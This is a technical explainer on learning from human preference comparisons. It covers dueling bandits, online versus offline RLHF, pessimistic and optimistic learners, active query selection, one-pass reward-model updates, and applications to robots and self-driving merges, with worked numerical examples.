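In research on language models, "online" often means only that the current policy writes the responses. A reward model fitted beforehand may do all the judging, with no new answers from people. Xiong and colleagues call this arrangement offline, because nobody asks people anything during training. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, call it online. The disagreement disappears if we ask separately whose behaviour is on show and who judges it:

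| | People judge | A fitted model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Old behaviour | Offline preference learning | Machine labels for stored clips |
| Current behaviour | Online preference learning | "Online" training in much of the language-model literature |

Generating new behaviour takes computing or robot time, while collecting new answers takes people's time, so a team needs to know which of the two improves the policy before it sets a budget.

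### Dueling bandits

The simplest mathematical model of online preference learning is the dueling bandit. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs it does not know. In the dueling version, it picks two options each time and sees only which one wins. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, introduced this version in 2009 and appeared as a journal article in 2012.

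Suppose a car has three styles of merging. Passengers prefer gentle to normal 60 per cent of the time, normal to brisk 70 per cent, and gentle to brisk 80 per cent, so gentle is the best option. The regret of showing a pair is the sum of gentle's margins over its two members, where a margin is the probability that gentle wins minus 0.5. Gentle's margin is 0.1 over normal and 0.3 over brisk, so showing normal against brisk has a regret of 0.4. Showing gentle against normal has a regret of 0.1, and showing gentle against itself has a regret of zero.

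The learner's total regret is the sum of these costs over all its comparisons. According to the survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), Yue and colleagues proved that the best achievable total is of the order of:

(K / Δ) · log n

K is the number of options, n is the number of comparisons, and Δ is the smallest margin by which any option beats another, which is 0.1 in the example. Increasing n from a thousand to a million only doubles log n, so the average regret per comparison falls almost to zero.

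The proof assumes that the options fit into a single order from best to worst, which fails if people's preferences run in a circle. It also assumes that the margin between first and third is at least as large as either of the two steps between them and no larger than their sum. The example meets this condition, since 0.3 equals 0.1 + 0.2.

*Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015) points out that a learner can keep its regret low only by comparing the best option with itself. Such a comparison provides no information, which was the flaw in volume removal, but here it is the right choice because a learner that already knows the best option has no reason to show anything else. Minimizing regret and learning as much as possible therefore call for different queries.

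Whether the worse option in a pair should count depends on the application. Chen and Frazier (2017), in *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, studied websites that recommend content, where a user can pick the better of two items and ignore the other. Their weak regret is zero if either option is the best, while strong regret is zero only if both are. They found an algorithm whose expected weak regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. Strong regret is more suitable for a car in use, because a passenger experiences both of the merges being compared.

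### From a few options to a reward function

Since nobody can list all of a car's possible merges, the learner needs a reward function, and regret is measured in reward:

regret of a pair = R(best) − [R(A) + R(B)] / 2

Saha studied this problem in 2021 for linear rewards. As Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, describe it, Saha's method keeps a set of options that could still be the best and compares the two members of the set whose comparison is most informative. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total regret after T comparisons grows no faster than:

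κ · d · √T

Here, d is the number of features. Because of the square root, quadrupling the number of comparisons only doubles the total regret, so the average regret per comparison halves. The guarantee holds if the reward is linear and people's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The factor κ can be so large that this guarantee is nearly useless. It is one divided by the slope of the logistic curve at its flattest relevant point. When one merge is far better than the other, nearly everyone chooses it, so the answers hardly show whether the difference in reward is 8 or 10. If rewards can range from −5 to 5, κ exceeds 22,000.

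Ben Yahmed and colleagues removed κ from the main part of the bound and allowed more general reward functions. Their algorithm, GINOP, picks the pair with the highest value of:

estimated R(A) + estimated R(B) + uncertainty about R(A) − R(B)

Suppose the estimates are 2.0 for gentle, 1.8 for normal and 0.5 for brisk. The uncertainty is 0.3 for gentle against normal and 2.0 for either of them against brisk. Gentle and brisk together score 4.5, gentle and normal score 4.1, and gentle with itself scores 4.0, because there is no uncertainty about the difference between an option and itself. The learner starts by comparing gentle with brisk. After answers reduce the uncertainty about brisk to 1.0, it switches to gentle against normal. Once the uncertainty between them falls below 0.2, it shows gentle twice.

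The researchers conclude that learning from comparisons is as statistically efficient as learning from observed rewards. This is consistent with the earlier point that a comparison carries at most one bit, because the result concerns how fast regret grows over a long run, up to logarithmic factors. κ still appears in a smaller term that can dominate early on. It also helps that a good learner soon compares options of similar quality, where the logistic curve is steepest. The proof requires the true reward to be among the functions the learner considers.

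### Prompts and trajectories

Theoretical work usually models RLHF for chatbots as a contextual bandit. The context is the user's prompt, and the whole reply counts as one action. After each comparison, an unrelated prompt arrives.

As in DPO, Xiong and colleagues keep the new policy π near the starting policy π₀. Training maximizes:

average reward − η · KL(π, π₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently two policies distribute probability. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each reply by exp(reward / η). If two replies begin equally likely and have rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, then with η = 0.1 the one with the higher reward gets 73 per cent of their combined probability. With η = 0.01, it gets more than 99.9 per cent. A small η therefore lets the policy follow the reward model closely, including its errors.

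A robot needs a fuller model than a chatbot, because each action changes the state in which it takes the next one. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treats a chatbot's reply as a one-step trajectory and extends its results to longer trajectories. With a linear reward, estimating the weights is the same statistical problem for a car as for a chatbot, but finding a good trajectory and trying it out are much harder for the car.

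### Four regimes

In practice, comparisons reach a learner under four regimes:

| Regime | What people compare | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | Behaviour recorded before training | The final policy |
| Iterative rounds | Batches from the latest policy | The final policy |
| Active choice of queries | Pairs the program picks for their information | The final policy, with few answers |
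| Learning during use | Behaviour the user actually receives | Total regret along the way |

A project can combine them, for instance by choosing queries actively within each round. The first three allow a poor option in a query if the answer is useful, since a simulated crash hurts no one and a labeller who reads a bad reply loses only a few seconds. During use, both options must already be good because the user experiences them. Answers also keep arriving during use, so refitting the reward model to all of them takes longer and longer. One-pass updates are meant to solve this problem.

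### Pessimism for fixed data

A policy trained on fixed data can favor an option that looks good by luck. Suppose people compared ordinary merges a thousand times but saw a merge into a very tight gap only once, and it won. The fitted model might give the ordinary merge a reward of 1.0, give or take 0.1, and the tight one 3.0, give or take 2.5. A policy trained on those estimates will always choose the tight gap, and no new comparisons will correct it.

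A pessimistic learner scores each option by the bottom of its estimated range. The ordinary merge gets 0.9 and the tight one 0.5, so the car chooses the ordinary merge, which people have judged often. An optimistic learner uses the top of the range, which is 1.1 for the ordinary merge and 5.5 for the tight one, so it tries the tight one. Optimism makes sense online because the next few answers will lower the tight merge's estimate if it turns out to be bad. If it is good, the learner has found an option that a pessimistic learner would have passed over.

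Zhu and colleagues proved that the difference matters. They found cases with only four actions in which a policy that simply maximizes the fitted reward falls at least 0.1 short of the best on average, however many comparisons the dataset contains. In the same cases, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Their general guarantee has roughly this form:

shortfall ≤ constant × c × √(d / n)

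As before, d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons. The number c is small if the comparisons cover the kind of behaviour the best policy would produce, and very large if they don't. They need not cover everything else the machine could do. Zhu and colleagues also show that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. They assume that people's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward is linear in known, fixed features. For a language model, fixing the features means training only the last layer of the reward model.

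Comparisons show only differences in reward. If every merge has the same value for some feature, such as the colour of the car, no comparison can reveal that feature's weight, so the uncertainty about any single merge's total reward is unlimited. But the uncertainty about how much better one merge is than a typical one may be small. The pessimistic method therefore measures reward relative to a reference behaviour. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common behaviour in the data.

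There is no simple formula for a large neural network's uncertainty, so developers approximate pessimism. They may train five reward models, average their predictions and subtract a multiple of the variance. If the models predict 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 for one reply, the average and the variance are both 2, so the reply scores 0 when the multiplier is 1. A reply that all five models score at 1 keeps that score and ranks higher. The KL penalty has a similar effect because it keeps the policy near replies like those people have compared, and Zhu and colleagues see their theory as a justification for it.

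### Optimism and the choice of queries

Collecting comparisons of the current policy's behaviour does not guarantee exploration. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that online preference training is still limited by what the learner produces. For example, people cannot express a preference for merging behind a lorry if the car never tries it.

Xiong and colleagues handle this by using two policies. The first is the best according to all the answers so far. The second explores: it differs from the first where the reward model is most uncertain, but only as far as the expected information justifies. People compare one reply from each. To come within ε of the best policy, the method needs a number of comparisons of the order of:

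d² / (γ² · ε²)

Halving the permitted error takes four times as many answers. The factor γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve, so large differences in reward again increase the number of answers needed. The guarantee holds without any earlier data, whereas Zhu's needs a dataset that covers good behaviour. It makes the same assumptions about answers and rewards. It also requires more rounds of collection than the reward has features, while the researchers' own experiments used three rounds.

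If a good dataset already exists, the second policy can be the starting policy. In practice, developers get a second policy by using an earlier checkpoint, sampling from the same model with more randomness, or generating several replies and keeping the one the reward model scores highest.

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) proved in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that choosing prompts at random can leave a gap in quality that does not shrink. Their counterexample can be illustrated with cars merging into traffic. In nearly every scene, the two possible merges differ only in speed, and people prefer the faster one. In one rare scene, the better merge is slower but leaves much more room. People care more about room than speed, in a ratio of 0.87 to 0.5.

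A program that never draws the rare scene has no information about room, so it gives all the weight to speed and picks the wrong merge when that scene occurs. With 10,000 scenes and 100 answers, the chance of this is at least 98 per cent, according to the proof. APO, the method of Das and colleagues, instead picks the prompt and pair of replies whose difference in reward is most uncertain. If the reward is linear in fixed features and people's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in reward between the best reply and the one the learned policy chooses shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of answers.

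The result depends on judging a policy by its worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 scenes, the mistake in the example would barely change the policy's performance. Average quality may be the better measure for a chatbot, but a car that mishandles one scene in 10,000 is dangerous. The argument for active choice therefore seems stronger for driving than for the language models Das and colleagues had in mind.

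Das and colleagues first tested APO by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write positive film reviews. A reward model trained on 5 per cent of the available comparisons, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on 40 per cent chosen at random. The second test used the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma on general conversations, and the researchers filled more than half the training set with near-ties so that careful selection would matter. The policy trained with APO beat the one trained on random comparisons in 60 per cent of head-to-head contests. A program supplied the labels in both tests. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) lists ten papers from 2023 to 2025 on query selection for language models, including the one by Das and colleagues.

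### Does fresh behaviour improve training?

Christiano's group had found that a reward model trained only on early clips could lead the policy to learn unwanted behavior. Tang and colleagues asked more narrowly whether training on fresh responses helps when two methods start from the same comparisons.

The offline method trained the policy directly on the stored pairs. The online method first trained a judge model on those pairs, then used it to compare new responses generated by the policy. The online method used no extra information from people, and the judge model's comparisons could be wrong.

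The researchers used a model with 11 billion parameters in place of people, first to relabel four public datasets and later to decide which policies wrote better responses. The policies and the learned judge had 770 million parameters each. Both methods used the same loss, which is related to DPO's, and the researchers compared policies that had moved equally far from the starting model in KL divergence.

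On all four datasets, quality rose at first and then fell as the policies moved further from where they started, which is the usual result of optimizing an imperfect measure too hard. At the same distance, the online policies were generally better, and their best results were higher on every dataset, especially for summarization and helpfulness. The researchers tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method, which if anything favoured the offline method. But they did not equalize the amount of computing, and the online method needs more.

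Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations.

Online training might do better than offline training only because it sees a wider range of responses. To test this, researchers trained the offline method on a shuffled copy of all the responses the online method had generated. This helped little on three datasets. Training on the same data in its original order reproduced online training exactly, and light shuffling did no harm, so the responses apparently need to be close to what the current policy would write. On the fourth dataset, from the public rating site Chat Arena, the shuffled data nearly closed the gap.

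Offline training barely improved on the starting model even with a new dataset generated by the best online policies, which suggests that the quality of the original stored responses was not the main problem.

The learned judge was better than an offline policy at telling good responses from bad, with 70 to 90 per cent accuracy in training against a peak of about 70 per cent. Yet offline policies that were better at this task did not write better responses. Online policies wrote the best responses, although they ranked the stored pairs correctly less than half the time. Offline training can succeed at ranking by making both responses in a pair less likely, as long as the losing one's probability falls further, and this improves the policy's own writing only indirectly.

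The type of loss, which pushes one response up and the other down, might be at fault. With a loss that only trains the model to imitate the preferred response, the gap remained except on Chat Arena. But with that loss, training on shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so the first explanation seems to hold for that loss.

Finally, the policies might have been too small. Policies with up to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap, but slowly.

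The evidence against the explanations is therefore strong for the main loss and weaker elsewhere. Offline training improved most reliably when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy. Data from later, better policies did not help unless it met this condition. Tang and colleagues conclude that offline methods need not do worse if developers keep refreshing the data, which makes them online in practice.

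### Fresh responses or fresh answers?

Xiong and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to separate the two costs. Every method could use about 77,000 comparisons labelled by a large reward model, which stood in for people. The offline methods got all of them at the start. The hybrid method got 25,000 at the start and 52,000 in later rounds, when each pair contained one response from its current policy and one from the starting model. The stand-in judge also scored the results:

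| Method | Labels from the stand-in judge | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating preferred responses | All at the start | 0.27 |
| DPO | All at the start | 2.15 |
| Repeated DPO on fresh responses, labelled by a smaller fitted reward model | All at the start | 2.59 |
| Hybrid, repeated DPO | In rounds | 2.67 |

The hybrid method scored 0.52 points higher than DPO. Fresh responses with machine labels achieved 0.44 points of this gain without new answers from the stand-in judge. So most of the benefit in this experiment came from fresh responses, which take computing to generate, and little came from new answers by the judge. The split is approximate because the two methods also differed in how they selected responses.

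When GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts, the hybrid method beat DPO 42 times and lost 13 times. Length may explain part of the improvement, because many automatic judges favour longer replies and the hybrid method's responses grew from 161 to 263 units of text over three rounds, compared with 241 for DPO. Xiong and colleagues still recommend human answers where a team can afford them, because a reward model becomes unreliable as the policy moves away from the data used to fit that model.

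Later work mostly agrees that fresh responses help. *CroCo* (2026) trained multilingual models on comparisons of their own responses, which improved one model in 10 of 14 settings and another in 11 of 14. When the first model learned from the second one's responses instead, it gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing. The paper attributes this to where the responses came from rather than their quality. But the model that supplied them was smaller than the one that learned from them (3 billion parameters versus 9 billion), so quality may have contributed.

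*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that a policy gave its own response a higher probability than one from an existing dataset in 84 to 96 per cent of pairings, depending on the model. Training on the dataset's responses therefore mostly adjusts the probability of responses the policy would rarely write.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) accepts that online training often does better but argues that offline methods remain worth developing. They are simpler and cheaper, and the theory of Shi and colleagues, described earlier, allows either kind to do better. None of these experiments compared the methods on the same combined budget for people's time and computing. For language models, the practical conclusion is that a team with a reasonable reward model should generate new responses before paying people for new answers.

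### The case for recorded data on physical machines

On a physical machine, generating new behaviour is the slow part. Tang's standard online run updated the policy 4,000 times, each time using two responses to each of 32 prompts, for a total of 256,000 responses. A robot arm that takes ten seconds per attempt would need almost 30 days of continuous operation to make as many attempts.

Recordings avoid most of this burden. People can compare them at any hour, several teams can use them, and training a new reward model requires no more driving. Learning from recordings is also safer. An optimistic learner tries the behaviour it is least certain about, which is reasonable when a chatbot drafts text but dangerous when a car is in traffic. A pessimistic learner keeps the car close to behaviour that people have already judged.

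Zhu's guarantee is only as good as the coverage of the data, and it depends on the differences between the compared trajectories. If a company records only careful professional drivers, the trajectories will be much alike, and comparisons between them will provide little information about the weights. The recordings will also contain few examples of a car recovering from its own mistakes. A useful collection needs driving of varied quality, from a simulator if necessary.

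A compromise is to work in rounds. A robot could record clips of its latest policy during the day, people could compare them in the evening, and training could run overnight. Tang's finding that slightly out-of-date data did no harm is encouraging for this plan, although it comes from work on text. Online learning can also start from recorded preferences. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes an algorithm that does this, even if the preferences come from a poor judge, and then refines its estimate with ratings as it acts.

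### From replies to robot movements

The statistical part of the theory carries over to robots almost unchanged. The choice model, the need for coverage, and the reasons for pessimism and optimism are the same whether people compare paragraphs of text or ways for a car to merge. The benefit from fresh data may be larger or smaller for robots.

Online preference learning probably helps robots more than chatbots, partly because robots' mistakes accumulate. In the bandit model, a chatbot's bad reply does not change the next prompt. But a car that drifts slightly to the left makes its next decision from a slightly unfamiliar position, where it may drift further. After a ten-second merge with a hundred actions, it may be in a situation that no recording contains. People can find these situations only by watching the current policy drive.

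But fresh data are harder to collect and judge for a real car than for a language model. A language model can write eight replies to the same prompt in seconds, and a person can compare any two of them knowing that only the reply differs. A car can merge into a given stretch of traffic only once, so a passenger's preference between two merges partly reflects differences in the traffic. Zhu's analysis of trajectories assumes that both start from the same state, which can be arranged in a simulator but not on a motorway.

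The starting points also differ. RLHF for chatbots begins with a model that already writes sensible text, so even the first comparisons are informative and nearly any reply is safe to show. The robots in many of the experiments described so far began by moving at random. Pretrained vision-language-action models give robots a starting point closer to the chatbot's, because their first attempts may already be worth comparing, but they don't make the arm move any faster.

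## Can the system learn from each answer once and then discard it?

The system can learn from each answer once and then discard it if the reward is a weighted sum of features that never change. It can then replace its record of past answers with one set of weights and one matrix, which records how precisely those answers determine the weights. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) describe such a method in *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (earlier titled *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*) and prove how well it learns. For a deep reward network whose features keep changing, the method has a little experimental support but no guarantee.

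### The cost of refitting

Programs usually fit a reward model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the weights that make people's answers most probable. These weights also minimize the total cross-entropy loss. No formula gives them directly, so the program starts from a guess and improves it in repeated passes through the data. With T answers it needs roughly log T passes, because the fit should be more exact when there are more data. One fit therefore takes time on the order of T log T.

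A single fit is manageable, but a car in use may have to refit after every new answer. Over the first 1,000 answers, even with one pass per refit, the program processes 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 answers. Over the first 10,000, it processes about 50 million. For T answers, the total time is on the order of T² log T, and the program has to store all T comparisons.

Designers can already limit this in simple ways. Refitting after every 100 answers cuts the work about a hundredfold, but leaves the model up to 99 answers out of date. Keeping only recent answers, as Christiano and colleagues did on Atari, caps storage and the time per refit, but loses the information in older answers. A one-pass update keeps a summary of the older answers instead.

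### One update, step by step

As before, w is the list of weights and ψ is the difference in features between trajectories A and B. Let p be the model's predicted probability that the person picks A, and let y be 1 if they do and 0 if they pick B. The program first computes the gradient of the loss for this answer:

g = (p − y) · ψ

The gradient shows how to change the weights to make the answer more probable. The program also computes the curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move:

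h = p(1 − p) · ψψᵀ

The square matrix ψψᵀ contains the product of every pair of entries in ψ. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model gives both answers the same probability, and close to zero when it gives one of them a probability near 1.

A matrix C holds the total curvature from all earlier answers. It starts with the same value, λ, in every direction. With step size η, the new weights are:

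new w = w − η · (C + ηh)⁻¹ · g

Multiplying by the inverse matrix amounts to dividing by the curvature, so the weights move only a little in directions that past answers already determine well, and further in the others.

The theory assumes a known limit on the overall size of the true weights. If the step takes the weights past that limit, the program moves them to the nearest permitted point (called projection), measuring distance with the same matrix. Finally, it recomputes the curvature of the answer at the new weights, adds it to C and discards the comparison.

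The two merges from the first example show why C has to be a matrix. Their features differ by (0.4, −0.4), so the answer gives information only about the trade-off between speed and distance. If λ is 1 and the predicted probabilities stay near 60 per cent, a hundred such answers raise the curvature along that trade-off from 1 to about 9. The curvature is still 1 for a change that raises both weights equally, so a later query about that change can still move the weights by a large amount.

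### Two answers in one dimension

Suppose the reward has a single feature, distance from the next car, and merge A always leaves one unit more room than merge B, so ψ is 1. Let the step size and starting curvature also be 1, and let the weight start at 0.

The model gives A a probability of 0.5. If the person picks A, the gradient is −0.5 and the curvature is 0.25, so the new weight is:

0 + 0.5 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

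At this weight, the probability of A is 0.60 and the curvature of the answer is 0.24, so C becomes 1.24. If the person picks A again, the gradient is −0.40 and the weight becomes:

0.40 + 0.40 / (1.24 + 0.24) = 0.67

The second step is shorter because the answer was less surprising and the accumulated curvature is larger. If the person had picked B the second time, the weight would have returned very close to 0, as it should after one answer each way. With a size limit of 0.5, projection would reduce the weight from 0.67 to 0.5.

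Refitting to both stored answers, with the starting curvature as a penalty on large weights, gives 0.675. The one-pass result before rounding is 0.671, so discarding the answers makes almost no difference in this small case.

### Maximum likelihood and mirror descent

Maximum likelihood uses the exact loss of every answer. Online mirror descent methods instead balance the loss on the newest data against the distance from the current estimate. As Li and colleagues explain, Faury and colleagues observed in 2022 that a quadratic function approximates the combined loss of the older answers well. Their method, an implicit form of mirror descent, uses this approximation for the older answers and the exact loss for the newest one. It can discard old answers, but each update still has no closed formula and takes several rounds of calculation.

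Li and colleagues use a quadratic approximation for the newest answer too, an idea they take from Zhang and Sugiyama. The formula above then gives the best weights, apart from any projection. In the one-dimensional example, the implicit method gives 0.673 after two answers, which is between the one-pass result and the refitted one.

| Method | Older answers | Newest answer | Time for T updates | Storage |
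|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting by maximum likelihood | Exact loss | Exact loss | T² log T | Grows with T |
| Implicit mirror descent | Quadratic summary | Exact loss | T log T | Constant |
| One-pass update | Quadratic summary | Quadratic approximation | T | Constant |

A still simpler version would approximate the newest loss by a straight line, using only its gradient. That also gives a closed formula, but it loses some of the implicit method's useful properties. The ηh term in the matrix is there to make up for this.

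### What κ does to the guarantee

The factor κ in Saha's regret bound depends on the largest possible difference in reward. If two rewards differ by Δ, one divided by the slope of the logistic curve is:

1 / [p(1 − p)] = 2 + exp(Δ) + exp(−Δ)

κ is the value of this expression at the largest difference that the features and weights allow. It grows exponentially:

| Largest difference in reward | κ | √κ |
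|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 150 | 12 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 148 |
| 20 | 485 million | 22,000 |

It would take about 5,500 queries with a difference of 10 to add as much curvature as one query between equally good options.

Earlier guarantees for maximum likelihood in effect treated every answer as if it came from the flattest part of the curve. The matrix C contains the curvature each answer actually had, so Li and colleagues could prove a bound on the error that is smaller by a factor of at least √κ. For learning during use, Saha's bound on total regret, κ · d · √T, becomes:

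d · √(κT)

This means κ times fewer answers are enough to guarantee a given average regret. The researchers measured κ at about 172, give or take 85, during one training run for a language reward model. At 172, the regret bound is 13 times smaller.

Those ratios compare what researchers have managed to prove about two methods. They do not show that a refitted model is 13 times worse, and the experiments found no such gap. When the program chooses its own queries, the new bound is no better than the one Das and colleagues had proved, and the only improvement is that the new method needs less computation.

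The square root also leaves the growth exponential, as the last column of the table shows. The main part of the bound for GINOP, the algorithm by Ben Yahmed and colleagues, does not grow exponentially. *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* introduces another algorithm, SE-POPO, for which the number of answers required grows only polynomially with the range of rewards. That paper focuses on heavily skewed preferences, such as those about questions with an objectively correct answer. Preferences about driving can be similarly skewed, since nearly everyone prefers a clean merge to a collision.

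### The test on language models

Li and colleagues tested the one-pass update on text, not on robots. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, turned each prompt and response into 4,096 features, and the reward was a weighted sum of them. The program could use 6,400 comparisons from a public dataset, UltraFeedback, picked either at random or by its own selection rule. The researchers also ran the test with a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Accuracy is the share of separate test comparisons that the reward model predicted correctly:

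| Update and choice of comparisons | Llama accuracy | Llama time | Qwen accuracy | Qwen time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, random | 69.5% | 4,876 s | 67.4% | 4,653 s |
| Maximum likelihood, chosen | 69.8% | 4,982 s | 67.3% | 4,701 s |
| One-pass, random | 69.0% | 1,456 s | 66.8% | 1,312 s |
| One-pass, chosen | 70.4% | 1,489 s | 67.1% | 1,325 s |

The one-pass update took less than a third of the time and was about as accurate, given the small differences and the margin of 0.3 to 0.6 points on each figure. With random comparisons, it was slightly less accurate than maximum likelihood on both models.

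A threefold saving is far less than the theory would suggest for 6,400 complete refits, but the maximum-likelihood program didn't refit completely after every answer. It used stochastic gradient descent, which improves the weights a little with each small batch of data. Both programs probably also spent much of their time running the language model to compute features. So the timings compare two practical training programs and don't test the difference between T² log T and T.

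The saving on Llama was 58 minutes of computing. Answering the 6,400 queries would have taken people about seven hours at four seconds each, the rate for short robot clips.

The preferences in this dataset come from GPT-4 rather than people. GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt on qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. The paired version treats the highest-scoring response as preferred and one of the other three, picked at random, as rejected. The experiment therefore measures how well a reward model reproduces GPT-4's ratings, and it provides little evidence about people who get tired or change their minds.

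With 30,000 random comparisons, the one-pass update reached a lower loss and a higher accuracy than maximum likelihood with stochastic gradient descent. The gap narrowed when the researchers added Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. They suggest that Adam already captures some of the curvature. If so, part of the one-pass method's advantage comes from using curvature, which doesn't require discarding answers.

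Another test simulated learning during use. A small language model wrote 64 responses at a time, and a separate reward model stood in for the user. The program paired the response it rated highest with another near the top of its ranking. Over 20 rounds, these pairs led to more reward than random pairs, the top two responses, or the best with the worst. This held for both ways of updating the reward model, so the benefit came from the choice of pairs.

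### What constant storage leaves out

The matrix stays the same size as answers accumulate, but it grows with the square of the number of features. With 4,096 features, it has 16.8 million entries. Storing a comparison takes only the 4,096 numbers in ψ, so the full matrix takes as much memory as 4,096 comparisons. Keeping the matrix and discarding the comparisons would save about a third of the memory with 6,400 comparisons, but would use more memory than storing them if there were only 2,000.

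Time per answer also grows with the number of features. Inverting the matrix from scratch takes on the order of 69 billion (4,096³) operations. Because one answer changes the matrix in only one direction, the standard Sherman–Morrison–Woodbury formula can update the previous inverse in about 17 million operations. Li and colleagues considered even this too much computation for large models.

Their program therefore never builds the matrix. It approximates the step with at most three rounds of a method called conjugate gradient, each taking time proportional to the number of features. It replaces the accumulated curvature with the curvature of the current comparisons plus a constant that grows during training. The constant shortens later steps equally in every direction. After a hundred answers about speed against distance, such a program would also take short steps towards raising both weights,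 although none of the answers was about raising both.

The selection rule is also an approximation. The program is meant to pick the pair whose difference in reward is most uncertain, but it actually ranks several responses with the reward model and pairs the highest with the lowest. Although this is quick, the answer to such a pair is often easy to predict, so it may teach the model little.

The proof also uses settings far from practical ones. If the features and the weights each have an overall size of at most 1, it requires a starting curvature of about 1.1 million for 4,096 features and about 560 for a single feature. At 560, the first answer in the one-dimensional example would move the weight by 0.002 instead of 0.40. The experiments used a constant of at most 0.8. They are evidence that an approximate one-pass update works, but the proof does not cover that version.

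### Robots whose networks keep changing

The method still works however much a robot's policy changes, because the method's guarantee concerns only the reward model. The guarantee holds even if each query depends on earlier answers, but the reward model's list of features must stay fixed.

Hand-designed features meet this condition. For the five features in Sadigh's driving simulator, the matrix has 25 entries. But 150 stored answers would take only 750 numbers, so refitting also takes little computation, and the delays in those studies came mainly from preparing the queries. One-pass updates would matter more for a fleet, since 10,000 cars each sending one answer a day about a shared reward model would produce 3.65 million answers a year. Li and colleagues also recommend the method for devices with little memory or computing power.

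A deep reward network learns its own features, so a summary of past answers goes out of date as those features change. Suppose one feature first measures the distance to the next car and, after more training, measures how fast the gap is closing. The matrix still records high certainty about that feature's weight, but that certainty comes from answers processed when the feature measured distance. To rebuild the summary, the program would have to run the old comparisons through the new network, which it can't do if it has discarded them.

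Designers can avoid this by freezing a large pretrained network and training only the last layer, as in the Llama experiment. But the frozen features may not include what people care about, and a weighted sum may be the wrong form of reward, as it was in the mini-golf study.

Li and colleagues tried updating all of the roughly 1 billion parameters in a reward model, and it performed about as well as one trained by maximum likelihood. This is encouraging, but they tested only one small model, on text, and left the theory of changing features to future work.

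GINOP does not assume a linear reward, and Verma and colleagues, whom Li's group cites, studied dueling bandits with neural networks. But a program with a bound on its regret may still need to store its answers, and storing them was still common in 2026. The online RLHF procedure in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits the reward model in each round to all the comparisons collected so far. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which trains a simulated robot arm from a vision-language model's judgements, also fits the reward model to a growing dataset.

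Discarding answers would also leave a robot's largest store of data, its past experience, in place. Methods like PEBBLE keep this experience and rescore it whenever the reward model changes. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the same for a traffic controller. If the reward model changed after each of 700 answers, rescoring a million stored moments every time would take 700 million calculations. The system would have to rescore less often, and would lose some of the benefit of updating immediately.

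Stored answers are also useful when people change their minds, as one participant in Lyu's study did about knocking over a can. In the one-dimensional example, suppose a person picks A in 60 of 100 queries, then adopts a new standard and always picks B. The one-pass estimate needs about 20 more answers to fall to zero. Refitting to all the answers would require just as many new ones, but a designer who has kept the answers can delete the first 100 and refit immediately.

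## How well does it work on real robots?

Training on people's comparisons has made real robots clearly better at tasks such as plating toast and setting a table, starting from policies that already had some skill. The evidence is more limited than in simulation because each test takes time on a physical robot, and many hardware results come from 5 to 20 runs per method. In several well-known studies of "preferences" on real robots, the preferences came from scores, corrections or another model, not from people comparing two runs.

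### One judgement per criterion

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, replaced the single question "which is better?" with several narrower ones. A person watches videos of two complete runs side by side, names the qualities that matter, and says which run did better on each. For example, the robot may pick up the toast with its gripper instead of the spatula in one run, which is unhygienic, and use the spatula but drop the toast in the other. A single overall answer wouldn't record what the person liked about either run.

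The reward model starts from a pretrained vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. It receives images from the run and a question such as "What is the score for hygiene?", scores each moment taking into account what came before, and adds up the scores. The program fits these totals to people's answers on each criterion with the usual Bradley–Terry model.

The criteria are written in ordinary text, so one network can handle all of them and can learn that "fast" and "speed" mean nearly the same thing. On the toast task, people used 41 different labels, which the researchers grouped into six topics.

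### A policy that takes scores as instructions

Freeform Preference Learning (FPL) then trains a policy by imitation, but it also scores every recorded run on a short list of criteria and writes the scores into the robot's instruction. It first rescales the scores so that 0 is average for the recordings and 1 is one standard deviation above average. If the average speed score is 10 with a standard deviation of 4, a run that scores 14 gets the label "speed: 1.0".

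The program also keeps the bad runs. A clumsy, unhygienic run serves as an example of how to act when the instruction specifies low smoothness and low hygiene. After training, a person writes high numbers into the instruction, and the policy produces the kind of movement that went with high numbers in training. Users can change the behaviour without retraining by changing the numbers, but they have to choose values that suit the task.

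The process can repeat, with the robot trying the new policy, people judging those runs, and the program retraining both networks. As a robot learned to fold shorts, people's attention shifted from whether it made each fold to wrinkles and final alignment.

### Results on four tasks

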